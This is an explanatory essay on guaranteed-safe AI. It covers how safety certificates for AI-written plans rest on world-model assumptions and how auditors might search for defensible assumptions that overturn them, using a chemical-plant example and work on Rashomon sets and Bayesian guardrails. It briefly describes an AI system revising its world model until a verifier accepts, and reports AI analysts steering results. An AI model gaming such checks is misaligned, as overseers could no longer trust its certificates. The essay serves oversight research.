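# Searching for the Modelling Assumptions That Overturn an AI Safety Certificate

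## What does a safety certificate for an AI plan assume?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for providing mathematical evidence that what an AI system is about to do is safe. The AI system proposes a plan, such as a schedule for running a factory or a policy for steering a vehicle, and a separate program checks it. If the plan passes, it receives a certificate, which is either a proof that the plan will never cause a certain harm or an upper bound on how likely or frequent that harm will be. Similarly, developers in aviation and nuclear power already have to show that a system is safe before anyone may use it. But the certificate directly applies only to a mathematical model of the world, and a person or AI system had to write that model and decide what to include.

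*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of approaches and defined it by three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, usually with a limit on the probability or rate of harm. The *verifier* is the procedure that checks a plan against the specification, given the world model.

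The definition also sets conditions on each component. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to provide a quantitative guarantee that holds "with respect to the world model". The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. This last condition is hard to confirm, because nobody can use a model alone to prove that it left nothing out.

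Formally, a specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (the plan) and a world model m. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible set. The guarantee therefore depends on m as well as π, and changing m alone may move the result outside that set.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that every strategy for making AI safe rests on some beliefs about the real world, and that those beliefs are at least written down in a world model. They point to probabilistic safety assessment in other industries, where the developer must state all the assumptions behind a claim of safety and the regulator, or society at large, can challenge them. That seems right, but it leaves open how a challenger should proceed when the model is long, an AI system wrote it, and every assumption in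 it looks reasonable.

### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if someone succeeded in building it:

- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made.
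- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps produced with the help of machine learning, that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no world model again, but this time because the specification holds in all possible worlds.

Engineers can write a good model by hand where they know or control the surroundings, as they do for some aircraft controllers. For a system that deals with human users, an economy or an ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that engineers can make a model accurate enough by hand alone. One alternative they propose is to have large language models write *probabilistic programs*, which draw random values for uncertain quantities and so define a probability for each outcome. They place these programs at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly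 people audit them.

The same program can therefore move from Level 2 to Level 3 unchanged, because experts have reviewed it. But if the experts judge the plausibility of each assumption separately, they can approve a model that is badly misleading as a whole.

### How a valid certificate can mislead

An example from the same paper shows how much a single assumption can change a failure rate. Two redundant components, such as two different sensors that detect obstacles in front of a car, each fail at a rate of at most 1/n. If the failures are independent, the pair fails at a rate of at most 1/n², which is one in 10,000 when n = 100. If every failure is instead caused by fog that blinds both sensors at once, the pair can fail one time in 100, a hundred times as often, even though measurements of each sensor on its own would be the same.

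Data may not settle which case holds. Suppose a maintenance log records twenty sensor failures, and in none of them did the other sensor fail too. The log supports modelling the failures as independent, but it hardly rules out that one failure in ten is shared, because a log like this would then still turn up about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). At that share, the pair fails a little more than once in 1,000, about eleven times the rate under independence.

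A modeller makes many choices like this when building a world model, such as which distribution to fit, which causal links to include and where the model should stop. The evidence permits several answers to each. A modeller who keeps choosing the answer that favours the plan will end up with a valid proof, accurate data and assumptions that are each defensible and that together let the plan pass. This can happen without intent. An AI system that revises its world model until the verifier accepts will arrive at favourable assumptions because it stops revising at that point. In experiments, AI analysts have steered results through choices of this kind.

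*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a certifier for robot plans that must be right about every model consistent with its data cannot approve a plan if any trajectory consistent with the data is unsafe. The certifier receives a fixed sequence of control commands, a simulator, and a handful of observed single steps of the real robot. If the planned path enters a region with no observations, any smooth model that fits the data can be changed there without affecting the fit. Adding a smooth bump of height *a* in one copy of the model and subtracting it in another gives two models that fit the data equally well. One step after the robot enters the region, their predicted states are 2*a* apart, and the data place no limit on *a*. The certifier can therefore only refuse, or return a predicted region too wide to be useful.

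Certifying anything therefore requires an assumption from outside the data. Huang and colleagues require a bound on how quickly the simulator's error can vary from one situation to the next. Observations can refute this bound, but they cannot establish it where nobody has observed the robot. A smaller bound narrows the predicted region and makes a certificate easier to get, so anyone who wants the certificate has a reason to prefer a small bound.

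One reasonable reply is to put the uncertainty inside the model. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a world model to return a set of probability distributions. For human behaviour, they suggest that the model specify a class of possible behaviours and that the verifier check the plan against each. A modeller unsure about shared failures could enter a range for them and have the verifier use the worst value. This is good practice and catches many cases, but someone still has to choose the range. The paper's illustration of model error has the same limitation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. Over 100 steps, ε = 0.001 gives about 90%, while ε = 0.01 gives about 37%. The guarantee allows for error in the model, but it depends on a value of ε that is no easier to establish than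 the original assumptions.

### Proofs get cheaper and assumptions do not

The main question about trust used to be whether the proof itself was right, since proofs about real systems were long and few people could write them. AI can now write them. Google DeepMind's agents wrote 5.3 million lines in the proof language Lean to check the compiled code behind the Signal messenger's encryption, and flagged about one percent of the codebase for humans to review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Nobody has to trust the agents, because a small program can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it.

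No comparable checker exists for assumptions. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a project that delegated most of its proof work to AI agents. Human reviewers still had to ask whether the formal specification was right, whether the team had chosen the right properties to prove, and which trust assumptions the results relied on, including the correctness of the tools that translate the code into Lean. The team also left side channels, meaning leaks through signals such as timing, out of scope, so a timing attack could succeed even though every theorem in the project holds.

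Physical systems bring more assumptions, and engineers have been less careful in writing them down. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) extracted 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Assumptions about the model were the most common kind. Authors rarely stated their assumptions in a precise and testable form, and often left those about neural components unstated. In Li and colleagues' account, a guarantee that holds in the model also holds for the real system if the assumptions hold for that pairing of model and reality. If an assumption fails, the proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to the real system.

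Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs the most prominent public effort in this area, draws the same conclusion. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the effort, a £59 million programme of mathematical assurance for AI that Dalrymple launched and Nora Ammann now directs. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that in November 2025 the agency dropped a planned phase of specialised machine-learning research because general-purpose AI was improving faster than it had expected. It turned to broadening its toolkit for modelling and verification.

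*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis for the programme from May 2026, predicts that as AI scales up the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People must understand and audit these carefully. Ammann wants auditing tools that expose edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that people can build justified confidence in what they audit. The thesis lists such tools among the capabilities ARIA would like to see developed, but does not prescribe a method.

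### The audit as a search problem

One way to build such a tool is to treat the audit as a search for a counterexample, in which the model varies and the plan stays fixed.

An *assumption* is any choice in the world model that the evidence does not determine, such as a parameter value, a probability distribution, a causal link or a boundary of the model. The *baseline* is the set of assumptions under which the verifier certified the plan. The *verdict* is the verifier's result, safe or unsafe, for a given plan and set of assumptions. The *assumption space* contains every combination of assumptions that the search may test. A *flip* is a change in the verdict from safe to unsafe when the assumptions change but the plan does not. A *witness* is a combination in the assumption space that produces a flip.

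"Admissible" means consistent with the evidence and defensible to a competent reviewer, according to a rule stated before the search began. Without such a rule, an auditor could easily overturn any certificate by assuming that both sensors always fail.

Write H(π, a) for the harm that the world model computes for plan π under assumptions a, and h for the limit in the safety specification. The baseline a₀ satisfies H(π, a₀) ≤ h, which is why the plan has a certificate. The auditor looks for an admissible a with

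H(π, a) > h.

The plan has to stay fixed because the regulator must decide about that particular plan. If the AI system could make a new plan for each set of assumptions, it might find a safe one every time, and the auditor would learn only that safe plans exist. The limit also stays fixed, because the audit is about what people should expect, and moving the limit would change what they are willing to accept.

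To check a proposed witness, a reviewer runs the verifier once on the altered assumptions and then argues about whether they are admissible, a question no program settles. Finding a witness may take a great many runs. Because the verifier needs to run only once to check a witness, an auditor can use any search method, including an untrusted AI system, just as a proof checker can accept proofs from untrusted agents.

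### A chemical plant with two shutdown channels

In an invented example, an AI system writes a plan for running a chemical plant. Industrial process control is on Ammann's list of possible applications. The process occasionally drifts into a dangerous state, which engineers call an upset. Two automatic shutdown channels are then meant to stop it, and either one is enough. If both fail, the operators have a last chance to recover by hand. If they also fail, a harmful event happens.

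The world model has four numerical assumptions. The figures are illustrative and come from no real plant.

| Symbol | Assumption | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Dangerous upsets per year | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| p | Probability that one channel fails when needed | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.02 |
| b | Share of channel failures common to both channels | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| r | Chance that the operators fail to recover | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.5 |

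The expected number of harmful events per year is

H = L × r × [bp + ((1−b)p)²].

The bracket gives the probability that both channels fail in the same upset, calculated as for the two sensors. A share b of each channel's failures has a cause that also disables the other channel, which contributes bp. The remaining failures are independent and have probability (1−b)p in each channel, so both channels fail this way with probability ((1−b)p)². Reliability engineers call this way of splitting failures the beta-factor model. Multiplying by L converts the probability per upset into a rate per year, and multiplying by r removes the cases that the operators rescue.

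The safety specification sets a limit of 5×10⁻⁵ harmful events per year, or one in 20,000 years. At the baseline b is zero, so the bracket is just 0.01², or 10⁻⁴, and

H = 0.2 × 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 2×10⁻⁶.

That is one event in 500,000 years. The plan passes with a factor of 25 to spare, which looks comfortable.

Now put all four assumptions at the upper ends of their ranges. The shared part of the bracket is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The independent part is (0.9 × 0.02)², or 0.000324. Together they make 0.002324, and

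H = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.002324 ≈ 4.65×10⁻⁴.

This is about one event in 2,150 years, more than nine times the limit. The verdict changes, even though the AI system would still run the plant the same way. If a reviewer accepts that all four values can be true at the same time, the combination is a witness.

Pushing every assumption to its worst value at once is crude. The plant's owner could fairly object that the four extreme values are each defensible separately but not together. A good audit should look for milder witnesses and be able to explain which assumptions overturn the certificate. Anyone can do that by hand with four numbers and a one-line formula, but a world model used in practice may have hundreds of assumptions, and a single run of its verifier may take hours.

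The formula also contains assumptions that are missing from the table. Multiplying by a single r assumes that the operators recover equally well whatever has disabled the channels. But a power cut could disable both channels and the control room's displays together, and r would then be close to 1 when it matters most. A search over L, p, b and r alone would leave out this link between the channels failing and the operators failing to recover, so an auditor has to add it to the assumption space before searching.

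### Existing methods and the lack of a trial

Most of the tools for such a search already exist in other fields. Engineers and statisticians use global sensitivity analysis to measure how much each input contributes to the variation in a model's output. Policy analysts use scenario discovery to describe the conditions under which a policy fails, and robust decision making to compare plans when people can't agree on the probabilities. People who test control systems steer their simulators towards a failure instead of waiting for one to occur at random. The method examined below combines these tools and applies them to the assumptions behind a certificate.

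As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a trial of such a search on a certified AI plan. Any argument for the method therefore has to rely on how its parts have performed elsewhere and on worked examples like the plant.

Huang and colleagues use the closest set-up, holding the plan fixed and asking what other models the data allow. Their certifier, ForeReach, checks whether it can approve a control sequence given a bound that someone supplies. It does not search for defensible alternative models that would overturn an existing approval, and it does not address world models written by an AI system.

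Computer security has a published method for searching over assumptions. Tools that verify security protocols check whether a given set of assumptions is enough for a security goal, but the designer has to guess which of those assumptions the goal needs. *Trust a Few* (Mittal and Thakkar, 2026) puts such a verifier inside a loop. The loop selects a set of assumptions and runs the verifier to look for an attack. If the verifier finds one, the loop records which assumptions would have stopped it, works out the smallest sets that would stop every attack found so far, and tries again.

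They ran it on 18 goals across ten protocols and their variants. In one simple case, a party B sends a fresh random number to a party A, who signs it to prove that A is present. The obvious assumptions are that A's key is secret, that B's key is secret and that the number is fresh. The analysis shows that this goal does not depend on the secrecy of B's key, but does need the other two assumptions. Mittal and Thakkar also modelled a repair to Kerberos, a widely used login system, and found that the client's check on the server did not need one of the stated assumptions.

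Each attack in that loop corresponds to a flip, so the study is good evidence that a machine can search assumptions using a verifier. The evidence applies less directly to world models. Mittal and Thakkar's candidates are a finite list of statements, each either assumed or not, while the plant's assumptions are continuous quantities. The missing link between power cuts and operators was also not on any list.

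ARIA has planned something similar in spirit. Its call for cybersecurity proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), acknowledges that verification removes bugs only relative to a specification, that the specification may be incomplete, that the threat model may omit real attacks, and that trusted assumptions may fail in deployment. ARIA therefore budgeted £2–3 million for an independent red team to try to break what other teams have verified. From September 2026, the work is scheduled in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week to attack it and one week for review. The red team's brief covers the whole assurance case, including its assumptions, but its targets are security software. ARIA cancelled the second funding round it had planned for cyber-physical applications, the part of the programme closest to a plan for running a plant.

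## Which alternative assumptions should count as admissible?

With all four assumptions at the upper ends of their ranges, the chemical plant's harm rate was more than nine times the limit. That counts against the certificate only if the ranges are right, and nobody has justified them yet. A regulator would learn nothing about the plan from a search with ranges set at either extreme. No plan for the plant can pass if an auditor may assume that the channels and the operators always fail. If the auditor may consider only the baseline, the search will never find a flip, and the owner can truthfully report that a complete search found nothing.

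Between these extremes, small differences in the ranges can decide whether the plan passes. For example, L and p could stay at their baselines while r, the chance that the operators fail to recover, is allowed to rise to 0.2. If b, the share of channel failures common to both channels, may rise to 0.10, the worst harm rate is 4.3×10⁻⁵ and the plan passes. If b may rise to 0.12, the worst rate is 5.1×10⁻⁵ and the plan fails. Anyone with an interest in the result could choose it by moving the limit on b two percentage points, so the rule for setting the ranges has to be fixed before the search.

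### Which assumptions can an auditor list in advance?

Nuclear regulators face a similar problem when they decide how far to trust a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), their counterpart of a world model. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) separates three kinds of uncertainty that come from incomplete knowledge. Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in the model. Model uncertainty arises where experts could represent part of the plant in several ways and none is clearly more correct. Completeness uncertainty concerns risks that the model leaves out.

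For a search, it helps to divide model uncertainty further, because some alternatives are much easier to write down than others.

| Kind of assumption | Example from the plant | Can an auditor list the alternatives? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter value | A channel fails 1% of the time | Yes, as a range |
| Distribution | Upsets arrive singly, at a steady average rate | Named families, but not every possible shape |
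| Dependence between events | The two channels fail independently | Yes, for events that the model names |
| Causal structure | Whatever disables the channels leaves the operators unaffected | In principle, for variables that the model names |
| Omission | Nobody bypasses a channel during maintenance | Only if someone has thought of it |

The boundaries are blurred. Raising b from 0 to 0.05 changes a number, but it also drops the assumption that the channels are independent. A change of distribution may matter only in combination with something else. If upsets come in clusters but their expected number per year stays the same, H can also stay the same unless a second upset arrives while the operators are still busy with the first.

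Dependence can also come from how engineers estimate a number. Drouin and colleagues give the example of two valves in parallel, where the system fails if neither opens. Engineers estimate both valves' failure probabilities from the same data, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for the other. An analyst who treats the two errors as unrelated gets a mean failure probability of 2.3×10⁻⁶ for the pair, when the correct figure is 6.0×10⁻⁶. This effect is separate from b, and a list of physical causes would not include it.

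A fixed set of variables has finitely many possible causal graphs, but the count grows quickly with the number of variables. Four variables allow 543 causal graphs without loops, and ten allow about 4×10¹⁸. An auditor can list every graph for a toy model, but has to choose which ones to consider for a real one.

When a model omits a risk, Drouin and colleagues recommend either extending the model or using a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the risk is too small to matter. This works only for known omissions, and they leave unknown ones to other protections, such as safety margins. An admissibility rule has the same limit, since it can only accept or reject alternatives that a person or program has proposed.

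### Uncertainty that the verifier already covers

The world model already contains some uncertainty. Computer scientists call a model nondeterministic when it allows several behaviours without giving them probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating human behaviour this way, with the verifier checking a class of possible behaviours, because it may be impossible for a model of people to be both readable and highly accurate.

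Suppose the plant's world model lets r take any value between 0.05 and 0.5 in this way. With the other assumptions at the baseline, the verifier uses the worst value, r = 0.5, and computes a harm rate of 1×10⁻⁵, a fifth of the limit, so the plan passes. An auditor learns nothing by trying r = 0.3, since the certificate already covers that value.

The set is still an assumption. An auditor can ask why it stops at 0.5, or change a different assumption and let the verifier take the worst value of r again. If b rises to 0.05, the worst harm rate becomes 5.9×10⁻⁵ and the verdict changes. With r fixed at 0.1, the same change to b gives only 1.2×10⁻⁵. Let N be the set of behaviours that the model leaves open. The verifier needs H(π, a, n) ≤ h for every n in N, while the auditor needs a single admissible a for which H(π, a, n) > h for some n in N.

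### Ranges from data or experts

The simplest rule is to give each assumption a range, taken from measurements or, where there are none, from experts. Good measurements exist for the plant's b. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and separated the independent failures from those with a shared cause.

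The plant's table gives a range of 0 to 0.1 for the shared fraction, which excludes the values that field data now support. Hauge and colleagues suggest 12% for shutdown valves and 15% for the transmitters that measure pressure, temperature, level and flow, with values from 11% to 20% across all the equipment they studied. Before their study, a competent reviewer might well have accepted the plant's range, because an earlier industry handbook had put the fraction at 5% for shutdown valves and 6% for transmitters. The earlier figures for the industry rested largely on expert judgement and on data from nuclear plants.

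None of the suggested values overturns the certificate on its own. With everything else at the baseline, b = 0.12 gives a harm rate of 2.6×10⁻⁵, and even b = 0.20 gives only 4.1×10⁻⁵. The witness with b = 0.12 and r = 0.2 is a much stronger challenge than one with four extreme values, because it needs only two changes and a field study supports one of them.

Data don't remove the need for judgement, though. Shared causes played a part in 68 of the 279 dangerous shutdown-valve failures that the installations' automatic checks had missed. This raw share of 24% is twice the value Hauge and colleagues suggest for the beta-factor model. If an auditor put it into the plant's formula, H would be 4.99×10⁻⁵, so the choice of estimator can use up nearly all of the remaining margin below the limit. The installations also differed greatly. Some had no shared failures for certain equipment and others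 had a great many, so a plant owner could argue for using the best installation's record, and a critic could argue for using the worst.

The rule also treats each range separately, so it doesn't resolve the owner's objection that values may be defensible individually but not together. That objection is weak for b and r, since a power cut could raise both.

### Every model that fits nearly as well as the best

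Another rule admits every model that, taken as a whole, fits the data nearly as well as the best one. Statisticians call this collection a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. According to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), Leo Breiman brought the term into modelling in 2001 to describe a set of good models with similar error rates.

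*Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) gives a formal version. If R(m) is the expected error of model m and m* is the best candidate, the set contains every m with

R(m) ≤ (1 + ε) R(m*),

where ε is the tolerance. This suits an audit well, because models that fit the past equally well can differ about the future. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) found this for forecasting models whose errors were within 5% of the best. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, extended the idea to agents that take a series of actions. They used formal verification to confirm that policies with different internal workings behave identically. An auditor needs the reverse arrangement, with one plan and many world models.

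The tolerance has no natural value. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses 15%, a midpoint in the range where the size of the set had stabilised. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) is more principled and admits models until the confidence intervals for their error rates no longer overlap. The tolerance then depends on the amount of data, the best error rate and the confidence level, and only the confidence level is chosen arbitrarily.

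Suppose the plant's maintenance log, like the sensor log described earlier, records twenty channel failures, none of them shared. The best-fitting value of b is then 0. Its logarithmic loss, a standard measure of error for probabilities, is exactly zero, because setting b to 0 gives probability 1 to what the log shows. A tolerance of 5% or 15% of zero is still zero, so the proportional rule admits only the baseline and the search can't vary b.

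A statistical cut-off is more sensible than a fixed range from a handbook because the admissible space shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the rule admits every b that would produce a log with no shared failures at least 5% of the time, b can go up to 0.139, which includes the 12% from the field study and also gives a flip when r = 0.2. If the log held 200 failures with none shared, the same cut-off would limit b to about 0.015, and raising r to 0.2 would give a harm rate of only 1×10⁻⁵.

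But fit can't distinguish between models where there are no data. If no power cut has happened since the log began, a model in which operators always recover from power cuts fits the log as well as one in which they never do. The rule admits both, and would also admit models that no engineer would take seriously. For the same reason, the certifier of Huang and colleagues couldn't approve a path through an unobserved region.

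In practice, the set may also be too narrow. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that finding every member is computationally infeasible, so researchers use a sample of the models they have trained instead. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, all 16 models that qualified on a housing dataset belonged to the same family of methods. Such a sample shows how much the trained models disagree, but it may miss a very different model that nobody tried.

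### Every hypothesis with enough posterior probability

A Bayesian rule for admitting hypotheses uses both the data and prior knowledge. Each hypothesis about the world gets a prior weight before the data arrive. Its posterior weight is the prior weight multiplied by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, rescaled so that the weights of all the hypotheses add up to 1. The rule admits every hypothesis whose posterior weight is high enough. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove guarantees for such a rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*

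Bengio and colleagues start with a committee of wise people whose theories of the world all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. To judge whether an action is dangerous, the committee could average its members' estimates of the risk, but if the correct member is in a minority, the average may be far too low. Taking the highest estimate avoids this, since it is at least as high as the correct member's. But real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues include only those with enough posterior weight.

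To form this set, they rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory is included if its posterior weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 1, only the top theory remains, and smaller values include more theories.

The guarantee depends on a condition on α. Let P* be the prior weight of the true theory and δ the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. If α < δP*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at every moment, however long the data continue. Whenever it is in the set,

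true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set.

The proof tracks the posterior weight of the true theory over time. If the data come from that theory, the reciprocal of its weight doesn't increase on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the weight ever falls below δP* is therefore at most δ. Since α is smaller than δP*, a theory whose weight stays at or above that level is always in the set. The observations don't have to be independent, which matters when an agent's actions affect what it sees.

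For the plant, suppose that only b is uncertain and that it has four possible values, each with a prior weight of one quarter. After twenty failures, none of them shared, the weights are as follows.

| b | Posterior weight | Harmful events per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.5% | 2.0×10⁻⁶ |
| 0.05 | 24.9% | 1.2×10⁻⁵ |
| 0.12 | 5.4% | 2.6×10⁻⁵ |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 5.1×10⁻⁵ |

The weighted average is about 6×10⁻⁶, well within the limit. (At these sizes, a yearly rate and a yearly probability are practically the same.) For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and α must be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. With α = 0.01, the set contains the first three values and the harm bound is 2.6×10⁻⁵, so the plan passes. For 99.5% confidence, α must be below 0.00125. With α = 0.001, the set also includes b = 0.25 and the bound rises to 5.1×10⁻⁵, just over the limit, so the same plan with the same data fails because the required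 confidence is higher.

The length of the list matters too. Nobody knows which theory is true, so an auditor who wants the guarantee has to set α using the smallest prior weight on the list. With a hundred equally weighted theories, 95% confidence requires α below 0.0005. A longer list therefore makes the rule more permissive, even about theories already on it.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated game. An agent chooses among ten levers up to 25 times. Each lever is described by ten binary features, and a hidden string of ten binary digits determines which features count towards the reward. Each reward also includes random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game, so seeking high rewards conflicts with staying safe. The agent starts by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible strings. Before each choice, a guardrail blocks any lever whose estimated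 probability of causing an explosion is above a cut-off.

Over 10,000 games, the results depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over all the theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. Large values of α were worst for levers with a true explosion probability of one half, where accuracy mattered most and the highest estimate in the set was usually too low.

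With 1,024 equally weighted strings, 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee once α reaches 1/1,024. The guarantee therefore applies only for very cautious choices of α. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, and an auditor has to weigh it against the protection the guarantee provides.

The guarantee also requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior weight above zero. The paper gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. A coin is fair, but the observer gives prior weight only to two theories, that it is biased towards heads and that it is equally biased towards tails. As the tosses continue, the posterior swings between the two without end, repeatedly coming close to certainty about a false theory.

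The plant has the same weakness, because all four theories in the table leave out the link between power cuts and the operators. Suppose that in reality b is 0.05, every shared failure comes from a power cut, and each power cut also blacks out the control room, so that nobody recovers. The harm rate is then

0.2 × [0.05 × 0.01 × 1 + (0.95 × 0.01)² × 0.1] ≈ 1.0×10⁻⁴,

twice the limit and about four times the bound that supposedly held with 95% confidence.

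Adding this theory to the list helps, but a log without power cuts can't separate it from the theory with the same b and no blackout. If two theories agree about every observation, the ratio of their weights never changes from the prior ratio. Bengio and colleagues make this point about a pair of theories that differ only in whether "harm" means harm that occurred or harm that someone recorded. A small enough α will probably keep both theories in such a pair in the set, if both have some prior weight. So in the cases that worry an auditor most, admission depends on the prior, which someone has to defend by argument.

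### Causal graphs with stated reasons

Social scientists have debated which assumptions to admit in their own models. In a *multiverse analysis*, researchers estimate an effect under every plausible specification of the model, sometimes billions of them, and report how much the result varies. If it varies a lot, they call the finding fragile. Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, argues that many of these specifications don't estimate the effect in question.

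It is hard to decide which variables to control for (hold constant in the comparison). A *confounder* influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so failing to control for it biases the estimate. A *mediator* lies on the path from cause to outcome, so controlling for it removes part of the effect. The same variable may be a confounder under one set of causal assumptions and a mediator under another, and the data alone are often not enough to determine which it is.

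Okubo therefore asks researchers to state the rival explanations as a small set of causal graphs. A mechanical test on each graph determines which combinations of controls are valid, and the researcher then runs the analysis separately for each graph. Every graph needs either a cited mechanism or an explicit reason for including it as a stress test, and the researcher has to say which it has. The set should include the least favourable explanation that the researcher considers defensible. To find it, the researcher can ask the colleague most likely to dispute the result to draw a graph under which the result fails. Okubo rules out graphs whose only support is that "someone might disagree".

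Excluding the specifications that no defended graph permits had a different effect in each of three applications:

- **Hurricanes.** An earlier study had claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, and a multiverse analysis had judged the finding fragile. Across 92 storms and four causal graphs, the effect stayed weak under every graph. The verdict of fragility stands.
- **Job training.** Estimates of a programme's effect on yearly earnings ran from about −$8,500 to +$1,700. The instability came from specifications that ignored what people had earned before joining, which no defensible account of the programme allows. Under the two defended graphs, the estimates averaged about $1,000. A randomised experiment had found $1,794, with a standard error of $633.
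- **Union wages.** In a sample of 595 American workers from 1982, the pooled analysis failed the usual robustness test and about one estimate in five was negative. Only 16 of the 768 specifications were valid under any of the graphs, and all 16 showed a positive and statistically significant premium, of roughly 7% to 11%. Here the verdict of fragility was reversed.

The reversal depends on which graphs are in the set. In a seventh graph, a worker's occupation before joining a union affects both membership and pay, and membership affects occupation afterwards. The data record occupation only once, so no choice of controls identifies the premium under that graph. Okubo therefore describes the reversal as conditional.

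The job-training case shows why counting flips can mislead a safety audit. If a plan comes out unsafe under a third of all combinations of assumptions, most of those combinations may rest on a causal story that nobody would defend. The union case shows that pruning can also restore a result, so people have reason to dispute how it is done. Okubo describes a dispute in political science in which Auspurg's rules for justified models accepted only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications. Ganslmeier and Vlandas, whose analysis was under review, replied that what counts as justified is contested. Writing down the causal graphs doesn't end such a dispute, but it narrows the disagreement to particular causal links.

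Comparing several candidate causal graphs doesn't correct an analysis if the right graph isn't among them. In one of Okubo's simulations, the true graph was missing from the candidates. The remaining graphs each gave a narrow range of statistically significant estimates, and nothing in the results indicated that all of them were wrong. In another simulation, a hidden confounder missing from every graph shifted all the estimates without changing any of the usual diagnostics.

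For the plant, this approach would replace a vague worry about dependence with three graphs. In the baseline graph, nothing connects the two channels, and the harm rate is 2×10⁻⁶. In another, a common power supply feeds both channels, and with b = 0.05 the rate is 1.2×10⁻⁵. In the least favourable graph, the same supply also feeds the control room's displays, and the rate is 1.0×10⁻⁴. Under that last graph, the plan becomes unsafe once b passes about 2.4%, which is below even the 5% in the old handbook. The auditor can check whether the graph is admissible on a wiring diagram. If the displays share the supply, the owner can't dismiss the witness as speculation. If they have their own, the auditor has to find another common cause, such as a fire in a cable room, or drop the graph. Field data and posterior weights can then set the numbers within each remaining graph.

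## What does global sensitivity analysis reveal about a verdict, and what does it miss?

Once the admissible range of each assumption is settled, the obvious test is to change one assumption at a time and rerun the verifier (one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis). For the chemical plant it takes four extra runs, each with one assumption at the upper end of its original range and the other three at the baseline.

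| Assumption changed | New value | Harmful events per year | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, upsets per year | 0.4 | 4×10⁻⁶ | 8% |
| p, failure of one channel | 0.02 | 8×10⁻⁶ | 16% |
| r, operators fail to recover | 0.5 | 1×10⁻⁵ | 20% |
| b, share of common failures | 0.1 | 2.16×10⁻⁵ | 43% |

Every run passes, and the worst reaches less than half the permitted rate. The owner could attach this table to the certificate and truthfully write that no single assumption overturns it. But making all four changes together raises the plant's rate to more than nine times the permitted one, and changing only b and r together is enough to exceed it.

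The separate tests miss this because the formula multiplies the assumptions. When r rises from 0.1 to 0.5, operators fail to rescue five times as many double failures. This adds little harm at the baseline, where double failures are very rare, but far more when b is 0.1, because double failures are then about eleven times as common.

### How much of the assumption space do separate tests reach?

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, made a geometric argument against one-at-a-time testing. Three assumptions can be represented as the three dimensions of a cube with sides of length 1 and the baseline at its centre. Moving one assumption by ½ from the baseline leads to the middle of a face, never to a corner. Every point these tests can reach lies on or inside the sphere that just touches the faces, which fills about half of the cube.

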